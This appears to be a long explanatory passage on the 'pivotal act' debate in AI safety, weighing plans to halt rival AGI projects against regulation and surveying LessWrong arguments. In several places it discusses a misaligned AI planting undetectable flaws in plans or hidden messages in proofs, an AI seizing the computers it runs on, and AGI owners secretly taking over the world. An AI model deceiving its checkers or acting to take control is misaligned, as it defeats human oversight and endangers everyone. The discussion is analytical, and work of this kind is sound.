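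This argument helps explain Yudkowsky's GPU example. He offered "burn all GPUs" as a mild overestimate of the power someone would need to stop everybody else from destroying the world in the next six months or three years. It had to be an overestimate for him to deny that he was recommending it, because if nothing smaller were enough, burning all GPUs would be the right answer.

He used the example to test proposals for aligning AI, asking how each could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He found that many clever-sounding proposals failed, because either the system could not do anything so powerful, or it could and the method no longer made it easy to align. Weak AI failed the same test. Using GPT-4 to give everyone on Twitter scientifically literate arguments would be "cool", he wrote, but another company would still destroy the world six months later.

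### Does the dilemma prove that no weak act exists?

One of the first questions LessWrong readers asked about *AGI Ruin* was how anyone could be so confident that no pivotal weak act exists. Yudkowsky answered that people had looked for one without finding it, and that there was no particular reason why one should exist.

The failed search for weak acts is not very strong evidence that none exist. Few people have looked, and those who have looked have reasons not to publish what they find. Yudkowsky himself keeps his preferred pivotal act private. Christiano argued similarly that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is little evidence about whether corrigibility can work, because society has spent so little effort on the problem.

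A reader offered a more general argument in his defence. A pivotal act has to disrupt the plans of other AI labs, and an AI that can do that can presumably also disrupt the plans of the lab that built it, including by taking control of the computers it runs on. This is a good argument about any act that other labs resist, but it doesn't apply if they consent. For example, an AI that helps inspectors monitor data centres whose owners have agreed to inspection doesn't need to be able to defeat anybody.

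The dilemma also depends on what "within human power" means. People may know how to do something but be unable to do it because it would cost too much, take too long, or need the agreement of governments that won't give it. A weak AI might help with cost and time. For example, it could read millions of shipping records to find out where chips have gone. A large enough staff of clerks could do the same work, and a mistake would produce only a false lead. Yudkowsky assumes that an AI is useful because it has ideas that people could not have, but it could also be useful because it does ordinary work more cheaply than people can.

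An undated LessWrong question, *Why can't we buy a pivotal event*, asks whether a safely weak AI could win something like $10 trillion on the stock markets, and whether its owners could use the money to have GPUs banned and destroyed everywhere. That sum is more than twice what Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips and the world's most valuable company, was worth in 2026, according to Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Other people would have to lose that money, and they would probably notice. Even with the money, the AI's owners would have to get every country with advanced chips to accept the ban.

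Even a pivotal act carried out by force needs acceptance. Another reader asked whether the US government could stop advanced chip production by military means, with no AGI at all. A commenter who had become relatively optimistic about pivotal acts without AI replied, but wanted two questions answered first. The first was whether a government would do it, keep its legitimacy afterwards, and avoid a world war. The second was whether the world would be better off, given that people would still have to solve alignment with the computers they had left. The reader answered that using an AI to burn all the GPUs does no better on either question, which seems right. An AI could make the act technically easier, but the other powers would be just as alarmed.

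By 2026, Yudkowsky was arguing in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that unlawful acts would not stop AI, even if people were desperate enough to try them. If one company were ruined, others would buy the chips it would have bought. If one researcher never made the next discovery, someone else would make a different one a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, and it would not even give them 5% more time, because research does not slow down in proportion to the number of researchers. He also argued that movements which turn to violence lose public sympathy and tend to fail. This answers much of Soareverix's 2024 post, since destroying hardware causes only a short delay if everyone is free to replace it.

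He thinks that a ban enforced by law in every country could work. The specialised chips would go into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. People already know how to inspect buildings and sign treaties, so the ban would require no AI and no new invention. But it is something "we can just go and do now" only if "we" includes the governments of all the major powers.

So the dilemma does not rule out acts that people understand but have not agreed to. Christiano thought in 2022 that ordinary influence on policy was a more likely route than an AI developer seizing overwhelming power. He admitted that success would be unusual by historical standards, but still gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival. A weak AI can provide labour and perhaps money for such an effort, but it cannot secure governments' agreement. An AI persuasive enough to win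 over every government would be one of the dangerous systems that the weak act was supposed to avoid.

### Is checking a plan easier than inventing one?

An AI might also find a plan that people could not have found themselves but could recognise as good. The AI would then be stronger than humans at finding plans, and humans would stay safe by checking its plans.

Yudkowsky argued that no pivotal plan works this way. The AI knows something people don't, that a certain series of actions leads to the world they want, so people can't use their poorer knowledge to work out everything else those actions will do. He compared them to people in the thirteenth century given the design of an air conditioner. They could follow it exactly and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of. He thought that if people can foresee all the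 effects of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field.

Christiano called this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that verification in practical research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

Factoring is an example of what he has in mind. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions before reaching 89, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them becomes enormous.

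But a pivotal plan is harder to check than the sum, where the checker only has to confirm that one pair of numbers works. Someone checking the plan has to confirm that nothing in it will kill everybody, and no single example can show that. They have to search for flaws, which also takes invention, and a misaligned AI may have chosen the flaw they are least likely to find. Reviewers in ordinary research seldom face an author who is smarter than they are and is trying to kill them, and if they miss a mistake, somebody can usually correct it later.

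Christiano's experience therefore seems a good guide to many of the plans an AI might propose, but not to the most dangerous ones. People could judge an AI's draft of an inspection treaty much as they would judge a diplomat's, but they could not judge a design for self-replicating nanomachines that way. The two of them disagree about which kind of plan a pivotal act would need.

### Theorem-proving AI as a test

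Mathematics is the best place to test the idea, because a formal proof can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. Each line must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a simple program can confirm that it does. A dishonest AI can refuse to give a proof, but a sound checker will reject any invalid proof it gives.

The theorem-proving device described on Arbital as not pivotal is even more restricted than this, because its operators throw each proof away once the program has checked it. They learn only that the theorem can be proved, so the AI cannot slip them a message in the text. According to the entry, MIRI would make the device a high priority for research if a reader thought of a spectacularly clever use for it.

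Yudkowsky said much the same to Ngo in 2021. If aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, he would try to build a "shallow mind". It would learn a huge number of simple proof patterns by playing against itself, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work. Humans prove theorems with the same general abilities they use to make tools and deal with other people, so an AI that was good at proofs might be good at those things too. Still, if he knew of a pivotal act that required only proving a theorem, he would drop everything else to pursue it.

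In April 2022 the LessWrong user azsantosk answered the challenge in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*. The AI would solve formally stated problems in finance, materials science and other fields, earning its owners at least $100 billion. They would spend the money on an international intelligence organisation that looked for dangerous AGI research. They would then try to persuade the researchers to stop, and would help enforce international bans. The post puts the annual budgets of the US National Security Agency and the CIA at about $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for an agency the size of the CIA for six or seven years.

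One commenter replied that this was two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. Many clever people were already working on the first, and the commenter thought the money was more likely to come from a billionaire or a government. azsantosk agreed, and noted that a rich backer could start at once without waiting for the AI. This is close to Yudkowsky's dilemma, because the part of the plan that would end the danger is the international ban, and people can already work on that. azsantosk admitted having thought much less about how to stop the research than about the rest of the plan.

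By 2026 AI systems were proving important theorems that mathematicians had not managed to prove, and people can check such proofs safely once they are formalized. Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that no superhuman output can be checked, but he was talking about pivotal outputs. None of these proofs has stopped anyone from building AGI, which fits Arbital's view that even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be pivotal.

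The proofs also came from general-purpose AI rather than a shallow mind. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong post from earlier in 2026, a mathematician described colleagues' alarm at almost daily news of amateurs getting career-making theorems from GPT. A commenter countered that the biggest results came from strong professionals who knew what to ask. Either way, they were using the kind of AI that also writes software and holds conversations. It may still be possible to build an AI that is good at mathematics and nothing else, but the first AIs to become good at it can do many other things.

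Proving theorems has done little for alignment so far, judging by the discussion under the post. One commenter explained that many of the open problems are either ill-defined or too hard to make headway on. Questions about what arbitrary programs will do are too hard, because programs are so varied that little can be proved about them in general. Questions about "counterlogicals" are ill-defined. These are suppositions about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and an agent might need them to think about what would happen if its own program gave a different answer. Nobody has agreed on what rules such suppositions should obey, so there is no theorem yet for an AI to prove. A working mathematician in the thread had the same impression.

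Some commenters there were less discouraged. One argued that keeping AI under control requires a mathematical theory of minds. Another had just opened a public collection of problems for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. Claude and GPT had produced more than 100 pages of these problems, in eight research areas, while he was writing a survey of the subject. AI may therefore help to state the problems as well as solve them, though listing problems is much easier than knowing which ones matter.

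The proofs may have had more effect on people. According to the post's author, leading mathematicians were joining OpenAI without having thought about the risk of extinction for even five minutes. The author mentioned one exception, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal in mathematics and had joined OpenAI to work on safety. The author mainly hoped to persuade the others not to join AI companies. Recruiting them to alignment research was "much more of a stretch goal".

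### Making people smarter

Human intelligence enhancement is the main candidate for a pivotal act that needs no AI. Arbital lists it as potentially pivotal if the best enhanced people would be clearly and qualitatively smarter than the smartest people alive today. They could solve alignment problems that nobody can solve now.

Weaker forms would not count, such as a very expensive method that added the equivalent of 5 IQ points and did not work reliably on people who were already very smart. A widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to at least 120 is a borderline case. IQ tests are scaled so that about 9% of people score above 120, which means the therapy would make that level of ability eleven times as common. It would help science and government a great deal, but it would not produce anyone smarter than the people who have already tried to solve alignment.

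Even a small improvement can have a large effect at the top of the range, depending on whom it helps. If IQ scores followed a normal curve exactly, raising everyone's score by 5 points would almost quadruple the number of people above 160, while raising only the scores of people of average ability would add nobody there. Neither result meets Arbital's standard, which calls for people beyond the present range, not more people near the top of it.

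Enhancement doesn't fit neatly into Yudkowsky's dilemma, because people can start on it now without a dangerous AI but can't finish it now. One reader of *AGI Ruin* proposed using a weak AI to help invent enhancements, such as ways to reduce the need for sleep or reverse the mental decline of old age. Enhanced researchers would then build a safe AGI before their competitors built any AGI. An AI that helps with biology might well be weak enough to be safe. But those improvements would mostly give today's researchers more working hours, and the plan still assumes that they finish before their competitors.

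In the comments on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter called human intelligence amplification "still insanely underresearched" and invited mathematicians and scientists to get in touch about working on it. The same commenter thought that even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to solving the alignment problem. Another commenter wanted mathematicians to work on enhancement and on preventing superintelligence, and took this to be essentially the position of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A sceptic replied that enhancement powerful enough to matter would require experiments on people, which governments would ban.

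Time is probably a bigger obstacle than the law. Some supporters hope that a future generation will be better placed to deal with alignment. If the method has to be applied before birth, a child born in 2027 would be twenty in 2047, and would still have to learn the subject before improving on it. Methods that work on adults would be faster, but none yet shows signs of coming near Arbital's standard. Enhancement also doesn't by itself stop other people from building AGI in the meantime, so its supporters usually pair it with a halt.

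## Would one act make the world safe for long enough?

A halt is useful only if it lasts until people have finished the work they needed the time for. A commenter under Mayer's post pointed out that melting all the world's GPUs once wouldn't stop AI development for long enough, because people would make more.

LessWrong readers discussed this problem at length under Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022). Critch objected to plans for the first company with a safe AGI to use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Most of the post is about the trouble such plans cause before anyone acts on them, but several readers asked what would happen after the shutdown.

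### The day after

One commenter on Critch's post had never understood what the team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs. The commenter argued that every government on Earth would treat the team as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself, governments would destroy it, rebuild the factories and carry on as before, in a more hostile world with a stronger urge to race. The AI would therefore have to be able to defeat every country's armed forces. To keep society from collapsing, the team would probably also have to become the government or persuade existing governments to cooperate.

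This reader doubted that an AI able to do all that safely would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one. An AI good only at designing nanomachines would not be enough. If the reader is right, the limited act loses its main attraction, that it doesn't require full alignment.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed that melting the GPUs once would not be enough, but did not think the team would need to defeat the world's armies, because a pivotal act need not make enemies of governments. An AGI might win people over with propaganda, or release nanomachines that are extremely hard to get rid of and do almost nothing except destroy GPUs. Wentworth gave these examples only to show how much pivotal acts can vary, and did not think they were good plans.

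The reader was not satisfied with either. Propaganda powerful enough to change every government's policy amounts to running the world, and people would find ways to build chips that the nanomachines did not recognise as GPUs. The reader added that if the strategy is workable, at least one version of it should look realistic. MIRI might be keeping such a version secret, but an outsider also has to allow that MIRI might be fooling itself.

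Wentworth still thought that aiming for a unilateral act was "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed than trying to get the major governments to act together. Both are unlikely, and the comparison doesn't answer the reader's point about alignment, because an act could be far more achievable than a treaty and still need an AI that nobody knows how to make safe.

### What enforcement would involve

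Yudkowsky had a lasting act in mind. In another LessWrong discussion, he said that nanomachines would count as a pivotal act if they melted all the GPU farms and then prevented anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. AGI development would stop until somebody chose to allow it again.

A rule like this becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose building an AGI takes 1,000 times as much computing power as the rule allows, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year. After ten years the requirement has fallen by a factor of 1,024, and people can build an AGI without breaking the rule. Research would probably slow during a ban, but its enforcers would have to monitor research as well as chips, and tighten the limit from time to time. They would also have to decide which computers hospitals and power grids could keep, and when to lift the ban.

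A task-directed AGI could leave those decisions to its operators, so it would not need to know how to govern. This is the best reply to the claim that a lasting act requires full alignment. But the AI would still have to work safely for years against people trying to outwit it, which is much harder than finishing one job and stopping. The operators would hold enormous power throughout, and their judgment would matter as much as the AI's alignment.

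They might not have to replace existing governments. In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought it would be enough to block all AI projects, remain militarily supreme, and use coercion and trade to get governments to help or at least not interfere. The commenter compared this to a feudal arrangement with a small central power. Another participant thought it misleading to call this taking over the world, since most people would take that to mean replacing governments. A regime with only one policy is less than a world government, but it would still have to win every serious confrontation over that policy, including with nuclear-armed countries.

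The first AGI project might also gain such power without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) discusses the possibility that, if AI improves itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. The project would then not need to seize extra power to carry out a lasting act, but it would still need an AI it could trust with that power.

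Another commenter under Critch's post expected most projects to fail much earlier, because the nearest state would seize a project as soon as it revealed that it had an AGI. The commenter also argued that intelligence does little to shorten the time needed to build things. An AGI can design new machines quickly, but its supporters still have to set up factories and supply chains, which other people could notice.

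People are likely to recover sooner from acts that demand less of the AI. A cyberattack, for example, would need fewer factories, and an AI might be able to carry one out well before it could design nanomachines. One participant imagined an AI that spent a month finding a few bugs in widely used software and then produced something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. But Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium, and AI companies would presumably restore their systems too.

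### Could aligned AIs defend everyone instead?

This enforcement would be unnecessary if aligned AIs could protect people from unaligned ones. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, examined that possibility in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). The post has 212 points, the second-highest score on LessWrong's list of posts about pivotal acts.

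Byrnes imagined that some people know how to build AGIs they can control, while others build AGIs that nobody controls, through carelessness or malice. Byrnes was pessimistic about relying on the controlled AGIs for protection, even if they came first. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them, and an AI that doesn't care whether people survive can use weapons that a defender would never use. The defenders' owners might also hold them back. To catch a hidden AGI, a defending AI might have to search other people's computers, which would usually be illegal and which its owners might not trust it to do.

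Whether a pivotal act is necessary depends on this balance between attack and defence. If defence is easier, the first project to build a safe AGI can leave its rivals alone and help everyone protect themselves. If attack is easier, one uncontrolled AGI may be enough to kill everyone, even if there are many safe ones, so somebody has to prevent it from being built.

*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* describes two kinds of attack. A hostile AI could work its way into the systems people depend on and then strike everywhere at once, or attack very early and fast through existing vulnerabilities. The proposed defence has separate protections for computer networks, biology and physical infrastructure, plus tools to help people make decisions and checks on whether AIs are aligned. Its great weakness is that an attacker can bring down the whole defence by winning in any one area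 that is enough for a takeover. Defenders also have to obey the law, unlike attackers, a point Byrnes makes too.

To illustrate the first point, suppose five such areas each have an independent 95% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is then about 77%. Nobody knows the real figures, and they probably differ a lot between areas. Programmers can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours, but vaccinating the world against a new disease takes months at best.

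An act that made defence easier might last without enforcement. One commenter under Critch's post compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people immune to all other viruses. Hardly anyone would want to lose that immunity, so the comparison suits a defensive act quite well. It suits destroying GPUs much less well, because the owners would immediately want to replace them.

### The pressure on whoever is first

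In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd argued that solving alignment might increase the pressure to carry out a pivotal act. Herd expected developers to use alignment mainly to build AGIs that follow their owners' orders. If nobody prevents it, more and more people will own such an AGI. Some owner may then order an attack, or let an AGI improve itself in secret until nobody else can resist it. Because whoever moves first would probably win, even owners who want peace have a reason not to wait.

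The first project to build such an AGI can foresee the standoff, and can avoid it only by keeping others from getting AGIs, which would be a pivotal act. Herd did not think this would be easy, because if AI improves gradually, rivals will be close behind, and stopping them is likely to be risky or bloody.

The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of AGI owners. As a rough calculation, if twenty owners each have a 1% chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 87%. With two owners, it is about 18%. The real chances would not be constant or independent, and treaties or fear of retaliation could lower them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Herd's argument is strongest if an AGI can attack without warning, or without anyone knowing whom to retaliate against.

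The argument gives the first project a reason to act but doesn't show how to do it. It also means the act's effects must last, because the danger returns as soon as AGIs begin to spread again.

### An AI that persuades people and switches itself off

Otto Barten's *We should think about the pivotal act again* (2025) proposes leaving enforcement to society. Barten's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, tries to inform the public about the danger of extinction from AI. Barten argues that the usual pivotal act tacitly requires the AI to suppress humanity forever, because people who were forbidden to make GPUs without being told why would eventually rebel. An AI that was already suppressing humanity could stop people from building a rival AI in many ways besides destroying GPUs.

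Barten would instead have an aligned superintelligence demonstrate its abilities without hurting anyone, explain the danger, and switch itself off. People would then choose whether to regulate AI and its hardware. Barten calls this a "gentle foom" ("foom" is LessWrong slang for an AI's sudden leap to superintelligence). The AI should try hard not to break laws or damage property. Barten also opposes giving it a fixed set of values, even through CEV, because the AI would impose them on people who disagreed.

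This version answers the world-government objection better than the nanomachines do, because the AI's job ends soon. But the AI still has to be superintelligent and willing to switch itself off, which is the kind of corrigibility that Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build. It would also have to explain the danger without manipulating anyone, and it isn't obvious how to distinguish a superintelligence's explanations from propaganda.

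A demonstration might not lead to regulation either. Everyone would have learned that superintelligence is possible and that at least one project knows how to make it. Some governments might decide to ban it, while others might decide they need their own. Barten's act is pivotal only if enough governments choose a ban and keep to it without help from the AI, which is gone by then.

### Reasons to hurry after the race is over

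Even a perfect halt may not give people as much time as they expect. Thomas Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024) describes "internal time pressure", meaning reasons to hurry that come from within the group in charge.

Cederborg made very generous assumptions to isolate this problem. A group of people with enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI that uploads them and removes every outside threat, so they can work for as long as they like. The AI keeps them all calm and sane, and ensures that any later AI they build will pursue exactly the goal they choose. By majority vote, they can launch a sovereign AI or take away the voting rights of members whose enhancement has gone wrong.

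The group has been improving its methods, testing each new version on only a quarter of its members. After the upload, members of the latest generation realise that the newest version has changed what they care about. If the others find out, they may take away the votes of the group's most advanced members, who would then have no say over the details of the sovereign. A proposal for a sovereign already exists, and nobody has found anything wrong with it. The group had planned to study it for a long time, but the latest generation now has a reason to launch it as soon as possible.

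With a quarter of the votes, they would have to persuade more than a third of the other members to get a majority. Cederborg thought they might well succeed, since they would be the most capable minds in the group and could use honest arguments. For example, they could point out that every further round of enhancement might produce a powerful mind with alien values that it could hide.

The danger is that the proposal has a flaw nobody has noticed. Cederborg's example is a version of CEV in which a kind of parliament settles disagreements between people. It gives extra influence to anyone who values hurting others for its own sake, and the more harm they want to do, the more influence they get. This version was fairly well known, but nobody noticed the flaw for years. The enhanced researchers might not do any better, because building an AI that pursues a chosen goal takes a different skill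 from seeing what is wrong with the goal. Cederborg compared this to the difference between putting someone on the Moon and predicting what the Moon programme will do to society.

Ordinary politics could produce the same pressure. Suppose a country needs a two-thirds majority in a referendum to launch a sovereign, and the side that has that majority is losing a little support every year. Its supporters may prefer to launch a design they haven't fully checked while they still have the votes.

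Wentworth objected to the original title of Cederborg's post, which said that a pivotal act might not buy a lot of time, because in Wentworth's view an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another reader, Martin Randall, pointed out that Arbital counts uploading researchers as pivotal even though the uploaded researchers might still fail. Wentworth accepted this. Cederborg changed the title anyway, because the old one implied that launching the limited AI had been good, and it might not have been.

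The main scenario shows only that internal time pressure is possible. A group that foresaw it could, for example, have the limited AI refuse to launch anything for the first thousand years, but people who disagreed about the future would also have to agree on that rule. Cederborg's remedy is to start looking for flaws in proposed goals now. The period after a pivotal act may be shorter than its supporters hope, which gives them a reason to fund theory before the act. In the earlier formula *a* × *s* × *w*, internal time pressure lowers *w*, the chance that people use the time well, and finding the flaws in advance raises it.

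### Stopping rivals or thinking faster

An act that stops rivals has to keep working for as long as people need protection. But if researchers are uploaded and run at high speed, they only have to finish their work before anyone else builds a dangerous AGI. At the speed in Arbital's example, a one-month lead would give them more than 800 years to think. They could then build a fully aligned AI, which could provide lasting protection.

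Wentworth gave what he called the standard objection to uploading, that people would have AI beyond human level before they could run human minds on computers. Another commenter replied that a second limited AI could design a factory for much faster computers, and thought the harder part would be getting a limited AI to do neuroscience well. This commenter also found the scenario a little silly because it assumes one lab is far ahead of all the others.

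A commenter also suggested keeping the AGI away from human brains. It would build a system for uploading living tissue, starting with tissue that contains little or no brain. The system would learn to copy tissue in general, and people would then test it on increasingly complex animals before using it on a human, without the AGI's involvement. The commenter thought the emulations would run inefficiently and that it would probably be too late by the time the hardware existed.

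Uploading does not reduce internal time pressure, which Cederborg illustrated with uploaded researchers. It also leaves the project exposed to any government willing to seize its computers, though the exposure lasts months rather than decades.

Thinking faster supports the claim that a pivotal act is easier than full alignment better than stopping rivals does. The AI has one piece of engineering to do, and its operators can switch it off once the researchers are running. An AI that stops rivals must stay safe while it spends years overcoming determined opposition, so it may be nearly as hard to align as a sovereign. But thinking faster works only for a project that is already comfortably ahead. Otherwise, someone would have to hold back the rivals first.

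## Does planning a pivotal act add to the danger?

A project that intends to hold back its rivals needs years to prepare. Before it has AGI, it has to hire people, deal with other companies and stay ahead of them. Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* is mostly about those years. Critch argued that the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it, and that the usual argument for having it is unsound.

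Critch objected to one kind of act, in which an AGI team forcibly shuts down every other AGI project. He counted a method as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. For example, a team might wipe its competitors' data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware without hurting anyone, flood the media with generated campaigns to get them closed down by law, or show what it could do and demand that they stop. His objection therefore doesn't apply to acts like uploading researchers, unless the project needs force to protect its lead.

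### Two premises and a conclusion

Critch had heard the same argument from dozens of people, and set it out in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless people align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably develop an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware, such as nanotechnology aimed at GPUs.

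Critch accepted the first premise, and would have accepted the second if it said "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". With that change, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the group with the AGI isn't the only one that could stop the other projects. Before a company has an AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible. Those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

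On the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's counterpart to LessWrong, one reader denied that this was a fallacy. The reader argued that people who reach the third step know outsiders exist but don't expect them to act. Telling these people that stopping dangerous AI is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote. This seems right. The argument depends on an unstated assumption that nobody else will act in time, and Critch's disagreement is with that assumption.

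Another reader asked why Critch accepted even the second premise, since a leading project with a safe AGI might protect people from other AIs by distributing vaccines, threatening to retaliate against attackers, or helping rivals reach agreements. The reader later admitted that a careful project might lose its lead to careless ones, because safety takes time and money.

A third reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need nobody's permission, and someone who already ruled the world would need no new technology. Everyone else needs some of both, and the less they have of one, the more they need of the other. Critch liked this framing. Neither of them mentioned it, but the trade-off also suggests that a project that frightens away potential allies, and so loses political ability, needs a more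 powerful AI to succeed, which is harder to align.

### What the plan does to its own team

Critch expected hiring to be the first problem. The project would need people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, or at least to put up with doing so. They would find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which would then stop supporting them. The team would also get along less well as it grew. Colleagues would leave for other companies, and a new employee with ordinary opinions would start to look like someone who might betray the plan.

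If the team does get a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the team down or defend themselves. Critch thought this would make rash action hard to prevent. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* adds a chief executive's worry that someone prepared to break into other companies for the greater good might also take their own company's AGI on a thumb drive and use it against that company. Critch concluded that these side effects might outweigh the act's benefit or prevent the act from happening.

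These are predictions, and Critch gave no example of an organisation that had gone wrong in this way. If they are right, planning a pivotal act would make it harder for a project to meet MIRI's standard for safety, because the plan would erode the trust that a safe project depends on.

John Wentworth drew nearly the opposite lesson about character. He sometimes advises people to think of themselves as villains, because he thinks most ideas of goodness come from stories, and fictional heroes never sacrifice one bystander to save ten. He suspected that many people object to pivotal acts simply because they sound like something a villain would do. This may be good advice for one person who wants to consider unpopular options honestly, but Critch was worried about an organisation full of people who had taken it.

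Critch also wanted people to stop joking about the subject. At meetings he had often heard people suggest that an AI company should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. Some took it back when he pressed them, but at least a dozen did not, and an outsider can't easily tell the two groups apart. Yudkowsky's GPU example has a similar problem. He can tell anyone who is shocked by it that he would never do it, but this would probably not reassure a worried government much while he keeps his preferred act private.

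One LessWrong reader argued that if talk of hostile plans damages relations with outsiders, as Critch complained, then his own post will make the damage worse, because it puts "intentions" in its title and treats them as sinister. The reader thought people had adopted the term "pivotal act" partly because it was neutral and let them discuss a difficult subject without alarming anyone.

### A small model of the race

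Critch thought the intention would also affect other companies. If the first company to succeed is going to shut down the rest, each has more reason to be first, both to keep some control over the future and to apply its own ideas about safety. Companies will also fear one another, because staff who change jobs will tell their new employers about the plan. Those employers may fear for their physical safety, since an operation against their hardware could go wrong. Critch expected this fear to make companies take more risks.

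The short post *Claim* models the racing argument as a game and claims that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive AI race dynamics. Two equally capable developers, A and B, each choose whether to race. The present situation is worth 0 to both. With probability *p*, racing causes an existential catastrophe, worth −1 to both. Otherwise, whoever develops the first friendly AI gets *u₁*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *u₂*. The post first assumes that the winner immediately controls all other AI development, so the world faces the risk *p* only once even if both race.

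The numbers below are illustrative, with *p* = 0.6, *u₁* = 1 and *u₂* = 0.5. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning.

| | Value to A |
|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 |
| A races alone | −0.2 |
| Both race | −0.3 |
| B races alone | −0.4 |

A will not start a race, because racing alone is worth less to it than the present situation. But if A believes that B is racing, A does better by joining in. The same is true of B, so each can end up racing only because it expects the other to, although both would have preferred the present situation. This holds even if the technology is more dangerous, because once B is racing, the world faces the risk whether or not A joins, and A can change only its own chance of winning.

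The result is different if the winner can't stop the loser. If both race, the world takes the gamble twice and survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Joining is then worth −0.72 to A, so A stays out even if B races. A pivotal act would remove the second gamble, so the prospect of one encourages A to join.

The model also supports the case for a pivotal act. If both developers will race regardless, the world survives with probability 0.4 when the winner can stop the loser, and only 0.16 when it can't. A credible plan therefore helps if the race was coming anyway, but is harmful if it starts one.

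One reader of Critch's post thought AI companies would race anyway, because they already have so many reasons to race that an intention to perform a pivotal act hardly adds to them. The reader also thought most advocates of a pivotal act would consider it much less necessary if anyone could stop the existing race. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter thought much the same fear already drives the race, with each company believing that if it doesn't build advanced AI first, another will and is sure to get it wrong.

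The first reader also doubted that developers could choose whether their AGI performs a pivotal act. An AGI working on almost any large, long-term task has a reason to prevent the end of the world, because the end of the world would ruin the task. Rivals might therefore fear the leading project whatever it says about its intentions. This weakens Critch's argument about racing, but not the argument about how the plan affects a team.

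### Costs compared with what?

Wentworth mainly objected that Critch listed the downsides of aiming for unilateral action without comparing it with any alternative. He thought an opponent had to argue either that a unilateral act would be so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for one would not reduce that chance much more than aiming for an act that governments carry out together. Most opponents seemed to him to believe the second. He estimated that unilateral action was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for how other people would react to the plan.

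Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intention. He argued that nobody can build a project able to carry out an invasive act without causing fear and panic at other companies along the way. Wentworth said he saw the point but that it didn't change the comparison. A third participant thought Critch's arguments were all true to some degree, but had not seen anyone work out how they balance.

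Some of the harm from planning a unilateral pivotal act falls on people outside the plan, so comparing its success rate with that of a joint act isn't enough to judge it. Suppose a unilateral act has a 1% chance of success and a joint act has a 0.01% chance. Suppose too that the world has a 30% chance of surviving without either, and that fear of the unilateral plan reduces this to 28%. The unilateral plan is a hundred times more likely to succeed than the joint one, but it adds at most one percentage point to the world's chance of survival and takes away two. If the world's chance without a pivotal act is only 1%, there is very little to lose and the unilateral plan looks much better.

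So the disagreement depends heavily on how likely the world is to survive without a pivotal act. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can ignore most of the drawbacks on Critch's list. Any estimate of that likelihood has to include the danger, described in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, that some AGI's owner will secretly use it to take over. Herd did not think better network security would prevent this, because the AGI could set up self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, and keep developing new weapons until one was good enough.

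### Acting without having planned to

The blogger Scott Alexander looked for a position between the two. He agreed that people shouldn't found what he called the "Let's Commit A Pivotal Act AI Company", but he proposed a norm that a good person who happens to end up with an AI capable of a pivotal act should take the opportunity. By then they would have learned that AGI had arrived, that other projects were probably close behind, and that regulation was too weak, since it hadn't stopped them.

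Alexander didn't expect the norm to make racing worse. He argued that bad people who want to seize power will do it whatever the norm is, and good people should be just as happy if another good person gets there first. In the model, this makes *u₁* and *u₂* equal, so A has nothing to gain by joining B's race. The norm works if developers trust one another that much, but Critch argued that plans for forcible acts destroy this trust.

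Alexander worried that a team might act before it was sure its AI was aligned. He saw this as an ordinary weighing of risks, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased. There are at least two reasons. A team that fears being shut down will be tempted to decide that its AI is ready. And if several teams can act, the outcome depends on the judgment of the most optimistic one. If five teams each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that their AI is safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 41%.

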